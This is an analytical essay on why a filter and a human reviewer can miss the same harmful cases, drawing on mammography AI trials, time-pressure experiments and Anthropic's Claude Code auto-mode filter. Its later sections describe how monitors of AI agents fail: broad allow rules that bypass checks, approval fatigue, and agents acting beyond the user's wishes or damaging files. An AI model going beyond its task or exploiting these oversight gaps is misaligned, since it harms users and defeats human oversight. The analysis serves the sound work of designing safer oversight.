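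The shop's reviewer is in a similar position. Of the 98,050 proposals that the filter doesn't flag, only 50 are harmful. A reviewer who approved them all without reading them would be right 99.95% of the time but would miss all 50 harmful ones.

Readers in the experiment had used the program before, in a trial where it missed at most about a third of cancers. This time it missed two thirds, and nobody told them. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often automation bias causes a missed cancer in ordinary screening, but it suggests that readers may not notice when a program gets much worse.

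In the earlier trial, 50 readers each judged 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, once with the program and once without. The trial found no significant effect of the program on average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed these data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* to see whether the average hid opposite effects. They measured each reader's skill without the program as the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of healthy patients wrongly recalled. They measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the program.

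For the 44 less skilled readers, the program increased the share of the 45 easier cancers they recalled by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most skilled, it reduced the share of the 15 difficult cancers they recalled by 14.5 points. The program had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. So most of its correct marks were on cancers that readers needed little help to find, and it mostly missed those for which a skilled reader's judgement mattered most.

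The second result is tentative because it rests on six people and 15 cancers, its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the boundaries between the groups after looking at the data. They also identified the best readers by their unaided scores, and some of those readers may have scored well by chance. Povyakalo and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much, because a reader's skill score was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they found. Even so, an average effect of zero is not enough to conclude that readers ignored the program.

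### Experiments with current AI

Those programs are now more than twenty years old, and current ones are much better at finding cancer. Readers can therefore be misled on fewer cases, but we can't infer from this how they behave on the cases that remain. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British screening readers judged 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, judged the same cases with a commercial AI program. The AI had missed 14 cancers in the set. On these, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they recognised) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

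That is a bigger fall than in 2004, and this time the same people judged the cases with and without the AI. But all ten read without the AI first, so something else may have changed between the sessions. On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, they raised fewer false alarms with the AI than without it, which is the opposite of what commission errors would produce. Both results would also occur if the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone.

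Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on points in the image slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain why the number of cancers found fell by nearly half. Some readers probably saw the abnormality and dismissed it, as Alberdi and colleagues had suspected.

Sánchez describes a larger experiment on wrong advice, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of programs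 in clinical use, and the readers knew that no patient depended on them, so the experiment shows that wrong advice can sway experts but doesn't measure how often it does in practice.

Experience seems to protect people better in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on readers looking for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in brain scans. When the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 23.3% of the time, down from 63.3% without the AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63.3% of the time either way. The study had only nine readers and 20 cases, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on the experts.

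Training may not be enough to stop wrong advice from misleading reviewers. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped. In another experiment, doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it did similar damage in both cases. A shop that replaced its filter with a second employee might therefore have much the same problem if one employee saw the other's verdict before deciding.

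People can also trust a program too little. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists the marks of a first reader, either another radiologist or an AI. Their odds of correcting an error were about twice as high when the AI had made it. Telling them who the first reader was raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. These results are only partly encouraging, because most of the difference came from rejecting the AI's false alarms, which does not help find the cancers it missed.

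The results for missed cancers are less reassuring. When the first reader, human or AI, had found the cancer, the second reader missed it in 13 of 316 readings, or 4%. When the first reader had missed it, the second also missed it in 32 of 52, or 62%. This gives a t of nearly 0.6, but the second readers never judged the cases without seeing a first reader's marks, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from deference and how much from cancers that are hard for anyone to detect.

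Other experiments have found that AI directs attention to the right places. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists were more accurate overall with AI than without. The RSNA, a society of radiologists, reports that the 12 participants spent more time on regions containing lesions when they had AI support, but that there was no evidence of a difference in their average sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear). These results are compatible with those of Taib and colleagues, who chose cases to include many of the AI's failures. If an AI finds most cancers, its correct marks can help readers more than its misleading ones hurt them, so readers can do better overall while doing worse on the cancers the AI misses.

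### A large trial with a good result

The strongest evidence in favour of AI support comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. It compared AI-supported reading with the usual reading of every examination by two radiologists. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. Lund University says the AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

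*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. The trial randomised 105,934 women and counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. If automation bias were making radiologists overlook many more cancers, the number of interval cancers should have risen.

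| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate did not go up. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues had set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did. News reports of a 12% reduction overstate the result, because the data are also compatible with no reduction or a small increase. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, and Sánchez reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. This is much better evidence about actual screening than any experiment with a few dozen readers and a test set full of the AI's mistakes, and it should count for more when a clinic decides whether to adopt this system.

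MASAI does not show that the AI and the radiologists fail independently. The radiologists made the final decision, so the trial measured how many cancers they missed with the AI's help. The same kind of miss rate fell from 10% to 8.5% when the shop's reviewer started copying, even though the joint miss rate nearly quadrupled. The radiologists' decisions could improve if their failures were independent of the AI's, but also if they copied it a good deal and it was right often enough.

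The trial also changed several things at once. The AI both decided which examinations got a second radiologist and marked suspicious spots, and either could have improved the results. Sorting by score can also give a radiologist a list with an unusually high share of cancers, which *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out may subconsciously change how readily the radiologist recalls someone.

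Data from Norway show that a large benefit can coexist with strong dependence. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* applied an AI program to past examinations of 1,254 women with breast cancer. The AI gave its highest score to 92.7% of the 949 cancers that screening had found, but to only 40.0% of the 305 interval cancers. If any lower score counts as a miss, the AI missed about 20% of all the cancers. Had it failed independently of the radiologists, it should have missed about 61 of the interval cancers, but it missed 183, three times as many.

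The AI can't have caused this overlap by influencing the radiologists, because the analysis was retrospective. Some of the cancers may not have been visible on the earlier images, in which case no reader could have found them. Still, the AI gave its highest score to 122 cancers that the radiologists had not found. Finding even some of those would be useful in a screening programme, although we would expect twice as many if the AI and the radiologists failed independently.

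A different Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the AI's results from the radiologists while they read, so the AI couldn't influence their first judgement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that an examination with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it, so the AI could add cancers that both had overlooked. Two radiologists plus the AI did better than conventional reading. This is more direct evidence that an AI can catch cancers that radiologists miss, but the same cancers can still be hard for both to detect.

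The MASAI team is now studying how the AI affects its radiologists. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team is running the same AI on the examinations that radiologists read without it. This will show which cancers in that group the AI would have scored low, so the team can compare how often radiologists found low-scoring cancers with and without the AI's output. The comparison won't isolate automation bias, because one radiologist read each low-scoring examination in the AI group, while two did in the other group. If radiologists missed more of those cancers with the AI, the lack of a second reader could be the reason.

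## What a short deadline does to human review

An employee who suspects that the filter is wrong needs time to check. At the shop, they might open the order history, compare the new card with the old one, or phone the customer. But refunds go out within minutes, and a rejection after the payment is useless. The decision window is the time between a case reaching the reviewer and a decision taking effect.

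A short deadline can weaken human review in three ways. Hurried reviewers make more mistakes of their own, they may rely more on the filter, and they sometimes run out of time before reaching a decision.

Extra mistakes caused by hurry do not make the two layers dependent if they are equally likely on every case, as random slips are. If such mistakes double the reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 20%, joint misses also double, from 5 to 10 in 1,000. If the reviewer instead copies the filter's label on 30% of cases, as in the earlier example, joint misses rise from 5 to 18.5 in 1,000. Leaving a review unfinished has the same effect as copying if the filter's verdict then stands.

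A short deadline probably adds the most reviewer mistakes on hard cases, because they usually take longer to judge. The filter is also more likely to miss these cases, so the covariance between the two layers' errors rises even if the reviewer never sees the filter's label.

### How much time the reviewer gets

The reviewer gets only what is left after the earlier steps have used their share of the time:

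Time for review = total time − detection − transmission − queueing

Suppose the shop allows five minutes between the agent's proposal and the payment.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Total time before the action takes effect | 300 seconds |
| Detection: the filter scores the proposal | 10 seconds |
| Transmission: software collects the order history and sends it to the reviewer's screen | 20 seconds |
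| Queueing: the proposal waits, on average, while the reviewer finishes earlier ones | 210 seconds |
| Left for the reviewer | 60 seconds |

The reviewer has one minute to catch a bad refund, though the shop may believe it allows five. If a competent reviewer needs 90 seconds on average, that is 30 seconds too little.

The long wait is surprising because this reviewer isn't overworked. Spread over ten-hour days throughout the year, 101,000 proposals come to about 28 an hour. At 90 seconds each, they keep one employee busy for about 70% of the time. But customers don't write at regular intervals, and some proposals take much longer than others, so a queue forms anyway. In the standard textbook model of a queue with one server, where u is the share of time the server is busy:

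Average wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)

This gives 90 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 210 seconds. If the reviewer were busy 50% of the time, the average wait would be 90 seconds, and at 90% it would be 13.5 minutes. A manager who fills the reviewer's idle time with other work can make the wait last the whole window without noticing.

By the same formula, small improvements can help a lot. A better screen that cut the review time to 45 seconds would leave the reviewer busy only 35% of the time and reduce the average wait to 24 seconds. The reviewer would then have about four minutes for a job that takes 45 seconds. A second employee on duty would cut the average wait even further, to about 13 seconds.

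A minute can be long enough for human review. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control. In experiments without a deadline, people usually take five or six seconds to decide whether two photographs show the same person. A passport officer can easily make that comparison within the target time, provided other checks don't take up the whole minute.

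### When the window closes first

Even with a time budget that averages 30 seconds too short, the shop's reviewer will finish some cases, because some arrive when nothing else is waiting and some are quick to judge. Suppose the reviewer finishes a random half of all cases, with the usual 10% miss rate. The system handles the rest by its default on timeout, the action it takes if the reviewer has not decided when the window closes.

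| Default on timeout | Harmful cases that pass if either layer can stop them | Harmful cases that pass if only the reviewer can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the action | 27.5 | 550 |
| Follow the filter's label | 27.5 | 75 |
| Hold the action until someone has reviewed it | 5 | 100 |
| Reject the action | 2.5 | 50 |

If either layer can stop a case and unfinished cases pass, the reviewer catches 22.5 of the filter's 50 misses instead of 45. A shorter window would lower that number further. If the reviewer never has time to finish, all 50 pass, even if an employee is still assigned to review them.

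In that arrangement, the same number of harmful cases get through whether the system approves unfinished cases or follows the filter's label, because the filter's own blocks stand either way. The shop's statistics would differ greatly, though. If the system approves everything on timeout, the review layer misses 55% of harmful cases, and multiplying this by the filter's 5% miss rate correctly gives 27.5 joint misses. If the system follows the filter's label, the review layer misses only 7.5%, which is better than an unhurried reviewer, and the same calculation gives fewer than 4 joint misses when there are still 27.5. The shop would have the most confidence in its review under this second rule, even though half of the decisions recorded as the reviewer's would be the filter's.

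Holding unfinished cases restores the protection but adds a delay. The reviewer in this example is busy only 70% of the time, so they eventually review every case, on average five and a half minutes after the agent proposes it. Customers would probably accept that. But if more than 40 proposals an hour kept arriving, the backlog would grow until the rate fell. Automatic rejection avoids the backlog but would turn away about 50,000 legitimate requests a year. Both rules also assume that doing nothing is safe, which is true for refunds but not for fire alarms.

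Timeouts do more harm if they fall on hard cases. In the earlier example with 900 easy and 100 hard cases, 23 got past both layers. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 reviews now time out, and those actions go ahead unless the filter blocked them. Joint misses rise only to about 24 if the timeouts are random, but to about 32 if they all fall on hard cases. In both situations, the shop could truthfully report that its reviewer finishes 95% of harmful cases in time.

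Two laboratory studies of airport baggage screening counted no response as approval. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, an image with no response within 20 seconds counted as a bag without a weapon. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, used the same rule with deadlines of 5 and 10 seconds, and told participants about it. One person in the 5-second group never pressed the key for a bag without a weapon and let the countdown run out instead. This was sensible, since both had the same result, but nobody reading a real log of approvals could tell such a person from one who had stopped looking. Rieger and colleagues also had to exclude three people from the 5-second group because, in the second half of the experiment, they either never responded or decided without uncovering any of the image.

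### Time–reliability curves

Nuclear engineers have tried to quantify the effect of available time with time–reliability curves. Such a curve gives the probability that operators have still not diagnosed a problem correctly a certain number of minutes after its first clear sign. An analyst works out how long the operators have, reads the probability off the curve, and uses it in the risk calculation as the probability that the human layer fails.

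The best-known curve comes from the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* by Swain and Guttmann (1983), usually called THERP after its method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Its standard values for a control-room team facing a single abnormal event are:

| Minutes since the first clear signal | Probability of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.01 |
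| 30 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 0.0001 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes, every extra ten minutes makes failure ten times less likely. Swain and Guttmann's estimates for those times are also uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, so the listed 10% probability of failure after 10 minutes could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

A later and simpler method, *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005), compares the time available with the time the task needs. It starts with a 1% probability of a wrong diagnosis and adjusts it:

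- If the time is inadequate, failure is certain.
- With about two thirds of the time normally needed, the analyst multiplies the probability by 10.
- With the normal amount of time, it stays the same.
- With up to twice the normal time, and more than 30 minutes, the multiplier is 0.1.
- With more than twice the normal time, and more than 30 minutes, it is 0.01.

Comparing the time available with the time needed is sensible, because ten minutes may be plenty for one problem and far too little for another. But the multipliers don't transfer well to other work. The shop's reviewer has 60 of the 90 seconds needed, exactly two thirds, so the multiplier is ten. That would raise a 10% miss rate to 100%, which can't be right for someone who finishes half the cases and catches most of the harmful ones among them.

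Real emergencies are too rare for either set of numbers to come from counting failed diagnoses. Swain and Guttmann relied mainly on expert judgement, and SPAR-H's creators compared its figures with those of earlier methods, including THERP, so agreement between the two sets is only weak evidence for either.

Such a curve is also hard to apply to a reviewer who works behind a filter, because it measures how fast people diagnose a problem after a clear signal that something is wrong. If the filter is supposed to give that signal and misses the case, the reviewer may never start looking, however many minutes are available. The joint miss rate depends on these unreported cases, which the curve does not cover.

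### Do hurried people rely more on an aid?

Across experiments, deadlines make people less accurate when they work alone. Rieger and colleagues had 45 novices search X-ray images of bags for guns and knives, half of the time with an automatic aid. The participants were right on 90.4% of bags with 10 seconds each and on 83.7% with 5 seconds. Accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points on bags with a weapon and 4.0 on bags without one, so most of the extra errors were misses. Some of those may have been timeouts, since an unanswered bag counted as safe. Hua and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which even professional facial examiners compared faces less accurately after seeing them for 2 seconds instead of 30.

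There is less agreement about whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on automation. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, cite *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008) for more reliance and Rieger and Manzey's *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2020) for less.

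In a follow-up from the first group, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues asked people to spot targets in a simulated drone mission with the help of an automatic aid. Those with little time depended on the aid more than those who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. This greater dependence improved the overall result when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

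Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, describe a similar result from another experiment. People with enough time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. Under time pressure they tended to follow it, and then did at least as well as the aid. Rice and colleagues saw time pressure as a possible way to stop people from underusing good automation, but the tendency to follow the aid is a problem when people are supposed to catch its misses.

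Rieger and Manzey ran two baggage-screening experiments, with 4.5 or 9 seconds per image and an automated aid of either high or low reliability. In the first experiment, participants saw the aid's advice before they inspected the bag, and time pressure harmed their performance as much with the aid as without it. In the second, the advice came after their own inspection, and time pressure harmed only those who worked without an aid. Time pressure did not improve performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. These results fit poorly with the idea that hurried people simply follow the machine, but performance is only an indirect measure of reliance.

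In the 2021 experiment, the aid was right on 85% of bags, and Rieger and colleagues likewise found no evidence that the shorter deadline made participants depend on it more. But when a bag contained no weapon, participants with the aid stopped looking sooner and uncovered less of the image. Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (2024) used a simulated medical search task and found that people searched less when they were hurried and had an aid. A highly reliable aid made up for the accuracy people lost to the deadline, but it could not make up for anything it missed in the part of the image that they no longer searched.

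### Faces shown for two seconds

Hua and colleagues recorded people's judgements before and after they saw advice from a simulated face-recognition system. The 129 participants saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and said whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the system's answer and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. The time limit applied only to viewing the faces, so participants could take as long as they liked to answer. The first-answer figures below are calculated from the published averages.

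| Viewing time | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

People who had seen the faces for less time changed more answers and gained more from the system. They had made more mistakes to begin with, and so disagreed more often with a system that was usually right. For every 100 wrong first answers, participants made about 48 changes when they had seen the faces for 2 seconds, 49 when they had seen them for 5 and 46 for 10. This rough check ignores the few pairs on which the system was wrong, but it suggests that people were about equally willing to defer to the system in all three conditions, rather than more trusting of it when they had less time. Hua and colleagues also attribute the extra changes to the lower accuracy of the first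 answers.

When the system was wrong, people's accuracy fell after they saw its answer, by 44% of its initial level with 2 seconds, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10 seconds. Automation bias made worse by time pressure would produce this pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant. Each participant saw only two wrong answers from the system in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

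Confidence made a clearer difference. On pairs where the system was wrong, participants switched to its answer 33% of the time if they had called their first answer a guess and 6.7% if they had called it definite. This fits the earlier suspicion that reviewers rely on a filter's label most when they are unsure. But confidence ratings were similar at all three viewing times, so this experiment gives little reason to think that hurrying people makes them defer by lowering their confidence.

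### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each session, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. When they worked alone, their estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, the errors were 11.7 and 12.2, so the aid seemed to compensate for some of the lost time, although the experiment could not confirm this statistically.

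Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the distance to the AI's estimate each expert seemed to cover, from 0 for keeping their earlier estimate to 1 for adopting the AI's. The average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. The increase was statistically significant, but the measure counts the size of a change and ignores its direction. Hurried estimates may also vary more between sessions, and some of that variation would register as reliance on the AI.

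The experts abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, on 19 of 280 images (about 7%) in each condition. A judgement counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the level of tumour cells that a particular genetic test requires. The AI was right on many of the 280 images, so the share of its errors that misled the experts must have been higher than 7%. In these cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each group and a wide spread among them, this difference could easily be due to chance.

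Two other papers appear to report on the same experiment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data with a statistical model that separates the influence of the AI's estimate from that of the expert's earlier one. The AI's influence was again stronger under the countdown, but still slightly weaker than that of the experts' own judgement. Experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI.

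Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, found that experts gave more weight to an AI's estimate when it resembled their own earlier mistake than when it contradicted them. This is a danger whenever the same cases are hard for both the filter and the reviewer, because the reviewer may take the filter's matching error as confirmation. Time pressure weakened this tendency but increased reliance overall. The three papers with similar findings describe the same group of 28 people, so they are best treated as a single experiment that found a modest increase in reliance.

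### Why the results differ

The effect of a short deadline probably depends partly on how long it takes to check the aid. If checking takes 30 seconds and the reviewer has 10, the reviewer can only follow the aid or guess. If checking takes 5 seconds, cutting the window from 60 seconds to 20 may not change anything. Rieger and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found more dependence partly because their deadlines were much tighter. Tunstall and Rice found that following the aid under pressure helped more when targets were hard to find, which is when checking takes longest.

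The aid's accuracy relative to the person's also matters. In the 2021 baggage experiment, participants were right on 88.3% of bags without the aid and 86.3% with it, so they had little reason to trust it more when hurried. The face-recognition system was right 92.3% of the time and unaided people only about 65%, so following it was usually a good idea.

Rieger and Manzey's two experiments suggest that the order in which people see the evidence and the advice also matters, since the aid offset the effect of the deadline only when people inspected the bag first. Inspecting first gives people a judgement to compare with the advice. If they see the advice first, they may spend the short time they have looking for whatever it suggests. But order can't fully explain why the studies conflict. The pathologists could see the AI's estimate while they worked, and they relied on it more under the countdown.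 The baggage screeners in the 2021 study had the advice before and throughout the task, but didn't rely on it more under time pressure.

The experiments also measured different things: how often people asked automation for help, how often they accepted wrong help, and how much of an image they searched. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied the first and found that people planning simulated missile strikes called on automation more often under time pressure, without a significant change in how they solved the problem.

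The cases that matter most for the joint miss rate are those where the aid misses something harmful, and these experiments included very few. In the 2021 baggage experiment, the aid missed only two weapons in the 120 bags each participant saw, both near the end of a block. The face-recognition system wrongly matched one pair of different people at each viewing time. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a deadline reduces checking time and causes more errors, but they don't show how much more often, in general, a hurried reviewer will repeat a filter's miss. That depends on how hard the task is, how good the filter is, and whether the reviewer can check its result in the time left.

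## Causes that weaken both layers at once

Time pressure makes the reviewer less reliable, and the event that causes it may make the filter less reliable at the same time. Suppose fraudsters start sending the shop a new kind of refund request one weekend. The filter learned from older frauds, so it misses more of the new ones. The extra requests also lengthen the queue, which leaves the reviewer less time for each one.

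A common cause is a single condition or event that raises the failure probability of several layers at once. It differs from the other two sources of dependence:

- With shared difficulty, the case itself is hard. A refund request from a hijacked email account is as convincing on a quiet Tuesday as in a busy week.
- With automation bias, the filter's label changes how the reviewer judges the case.
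- With a common cause, something around the two layers changes, and both become more likely to miss the same case even if neither sees the other's verdict.

A common cause can be told apart from a hard case or a reviewer's reliance on the filter's label by changing the conditions and keeping the case the same. If both layers would be more likely to catch it on a quiet day, under a better policy or with a working screen, a common cause was involved. The three often occur together, since a busy weekend can bring harder cases and make the reviewer rely on the filter's label.

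### Good periods and bad periods

Suppose conditions at the shop are normal 90% of the time and bad the other 10%. Harmful cases arrive at a steady rate, and the two layers fail independently within each kind of period.

| | Normal periods | Bad periods | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter misses | 3% | 23% | 5% |
| Reviewer misses | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Both miss | 0.15% | 12.65% | 1.4% |

P(both miss) = 0.9 × 0.03 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.23 × 0.55 = 0.014

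The yearly averages are still 5% and 10%, but 14 in 1,000 harmful cases get past both layers instead of 5. About 13 of those 14 get through during the bad tenth of the year.

This is the same covariance as in the example with easy and hard cases, except that here the conditions vary and the cases don't. With only two conditions, it has a simple form:

Covariance = share of normal periods × share of bad periods × rise in the filter's miss rate × rise in the reviewer's miss rate

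That gives 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.009, which is the gap between 0.5% and 1.4%. Because the gap depends on the product of the two rises, a condition that weakens only one layer creates no dependence. It still lets more harmful cases through, but multiplying the average miss rates gives the correct combined miss rate.

Even a careful test can miss this dependence if the shop runs it in an ordinary week. It will find miss rates of 3% and 5%, joint misses of 0.15%, and no sign of dependence. The results will be correct for that week, but the joint miss rate over the whole year is more than nine times as high. If bad periods also attracted more fraud, so that they contained 30% of the year's harmful cases instead of 10%, 3.9% of harmful cases would get past both layers.

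Unlike shared difficulty, common causes are sometimes predictable. The shop can't count the frauds it is missing on a busy Saturday, but it can see how long the queue is. If it held every payment during bad periods and reviewed the requests once conditions returned to normal, the joint miss rate would fall to 0.15%.

### Where common causes come from

Surges like the weekend of new frauds are worst when the filter passes its doubtful cases to the reviewer. The shop's reviewer can handle 40 proposals an hour at 90 seconds each. If a filter that passes on only doubtful cases suddenly flags most proposals as doubtful, the reviewer gets the most work just when the filter is least reliable.

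Claude Code is a program in which an AI agent writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that judges the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. This is a sensible precaution, and nothing suggests it has caused harm, but it means a situation the filter handles badly can also create extra work for the user.

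A written policy can cause both layers to miss the same case, even without time pressure. Suppose the shop's fraud rules don't cover customers who change the delivery address after a parcel has left. A filter built from those rules and an employee trained on them will both let such requests through, and applying the rules more accurately won't help. Ghanem makes the same point about software: no check that compares a program with its specification will catch an error in the specification.

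Claude Code users write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules allowed, for instance, any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. Claude Code applies the rules before the filter checks a command, so one careless rule could bypass both the person and the filter. Anthropic therefore suspends the broadest rules while the filter is on. Narrower rules stay in force, and the company concedes that its list of dangerous rules will never be complete.

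*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which written rules also did badly. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies they wrote in advance stopped fewer actions beyond the agent's task than either approving actions one by one or letting a model decide.

Reviewers' blind spots can also get into the filter through its training data. Anthropic tuned and tested its filter on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In each case, an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. If an employee wrongly approved an action and nobody noticed, it can't be among the 52. The filter therefore isn't tuned on the actions a person is most likely to miss again, and its measured miss rate doesn't include them.

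Past approvals can cause errors in this filter more directly. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier. A careless approval can therefore help a later action get past the filter. This is the reverse of automation bias, because the person's decision affects the filter's output.

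Bad information can also mislead both layers. If the software that collects order histories fails and shows last month's data, the shop's filter and its employee will both use that data to judge today's refunds. A display can also leave out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them uninformative prompts contributed to the damage. For instance, a one-line request to run a setup script can look routine even when the script contains something dangerous. A filter that read only that line would have no more information than the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products consist of only a line like this.

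Anthropic's filter avoids part of this problem because it also evaluates the contents of scripts the agent wrote. It doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent reads, so a hostile instruction hidden in one of them can't mislead both the agent and the filter.

Finally, managers can weaken both layers with one decision. Before the holidays, the shop might loosen its filter to annoy fewer customers and halve the time for each review. If each layer's miss rate doubles, joint misses quadruple from 5 to 20 in 1,000, even if the layers still fail independently at the new settings. A manager who looked at only one layer would see its miss rate double but not the larger rise in joint misses.

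Anthropic wanted to interrupt users less often, and this affected both layers. The first stage of its filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 harmful ones. A second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first one flags, cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. That 17% is uncertain because it amounts to about nine actions. By the usual statistical formula, the true rate could be from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send out sensitive data, the filter missed 5.7%. To reduce interruptions, Anthropic also dropped most of the prompts that asked a person for approval. It argues that this is a big improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, but admits that it is arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully.

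### Approval fatigue

The prompts were dropped mainly because people seemed to have stopped reading them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses the term approval fatigue for the way users stop paying close attention when they have to approve one step after another. Some users turn the prompts off. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports of file damage, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* explains that without it, users can face hundreds of prompts in a session.

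Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through, each tester saw one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The filter judged the same commands separately. The published counts imply the following results:

| | Filter blocked | Filter allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
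| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the filter caught 89%. If they had failed independently, both would have missed about 100 commands, and they actually missed 110. This small difference is weak evidence of independence, because people missed so many commands that the number would have been only 116 even if they had missed every command the filter missed. People rejected 15% of the dangerous commands that the filter blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful on the commands where they were needed most.

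Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the filter's performance didn't change. Fatigue therefore eliminated most of what the person contributed, but it didn't create any dependence between the two layers. Fatigue becomes part of a common cause if whatever increases the number of prompts also makes the filter worse, as the new frauds did at the shop.

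Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify a change to it. The testers worked on projects that weren't their own and had nothing to lose, so developers may well be more careful with their own files. People who get through more than 50 prompts in a session may be quick to approve from the start, in which case fatigue doesn't explain all of the decline.

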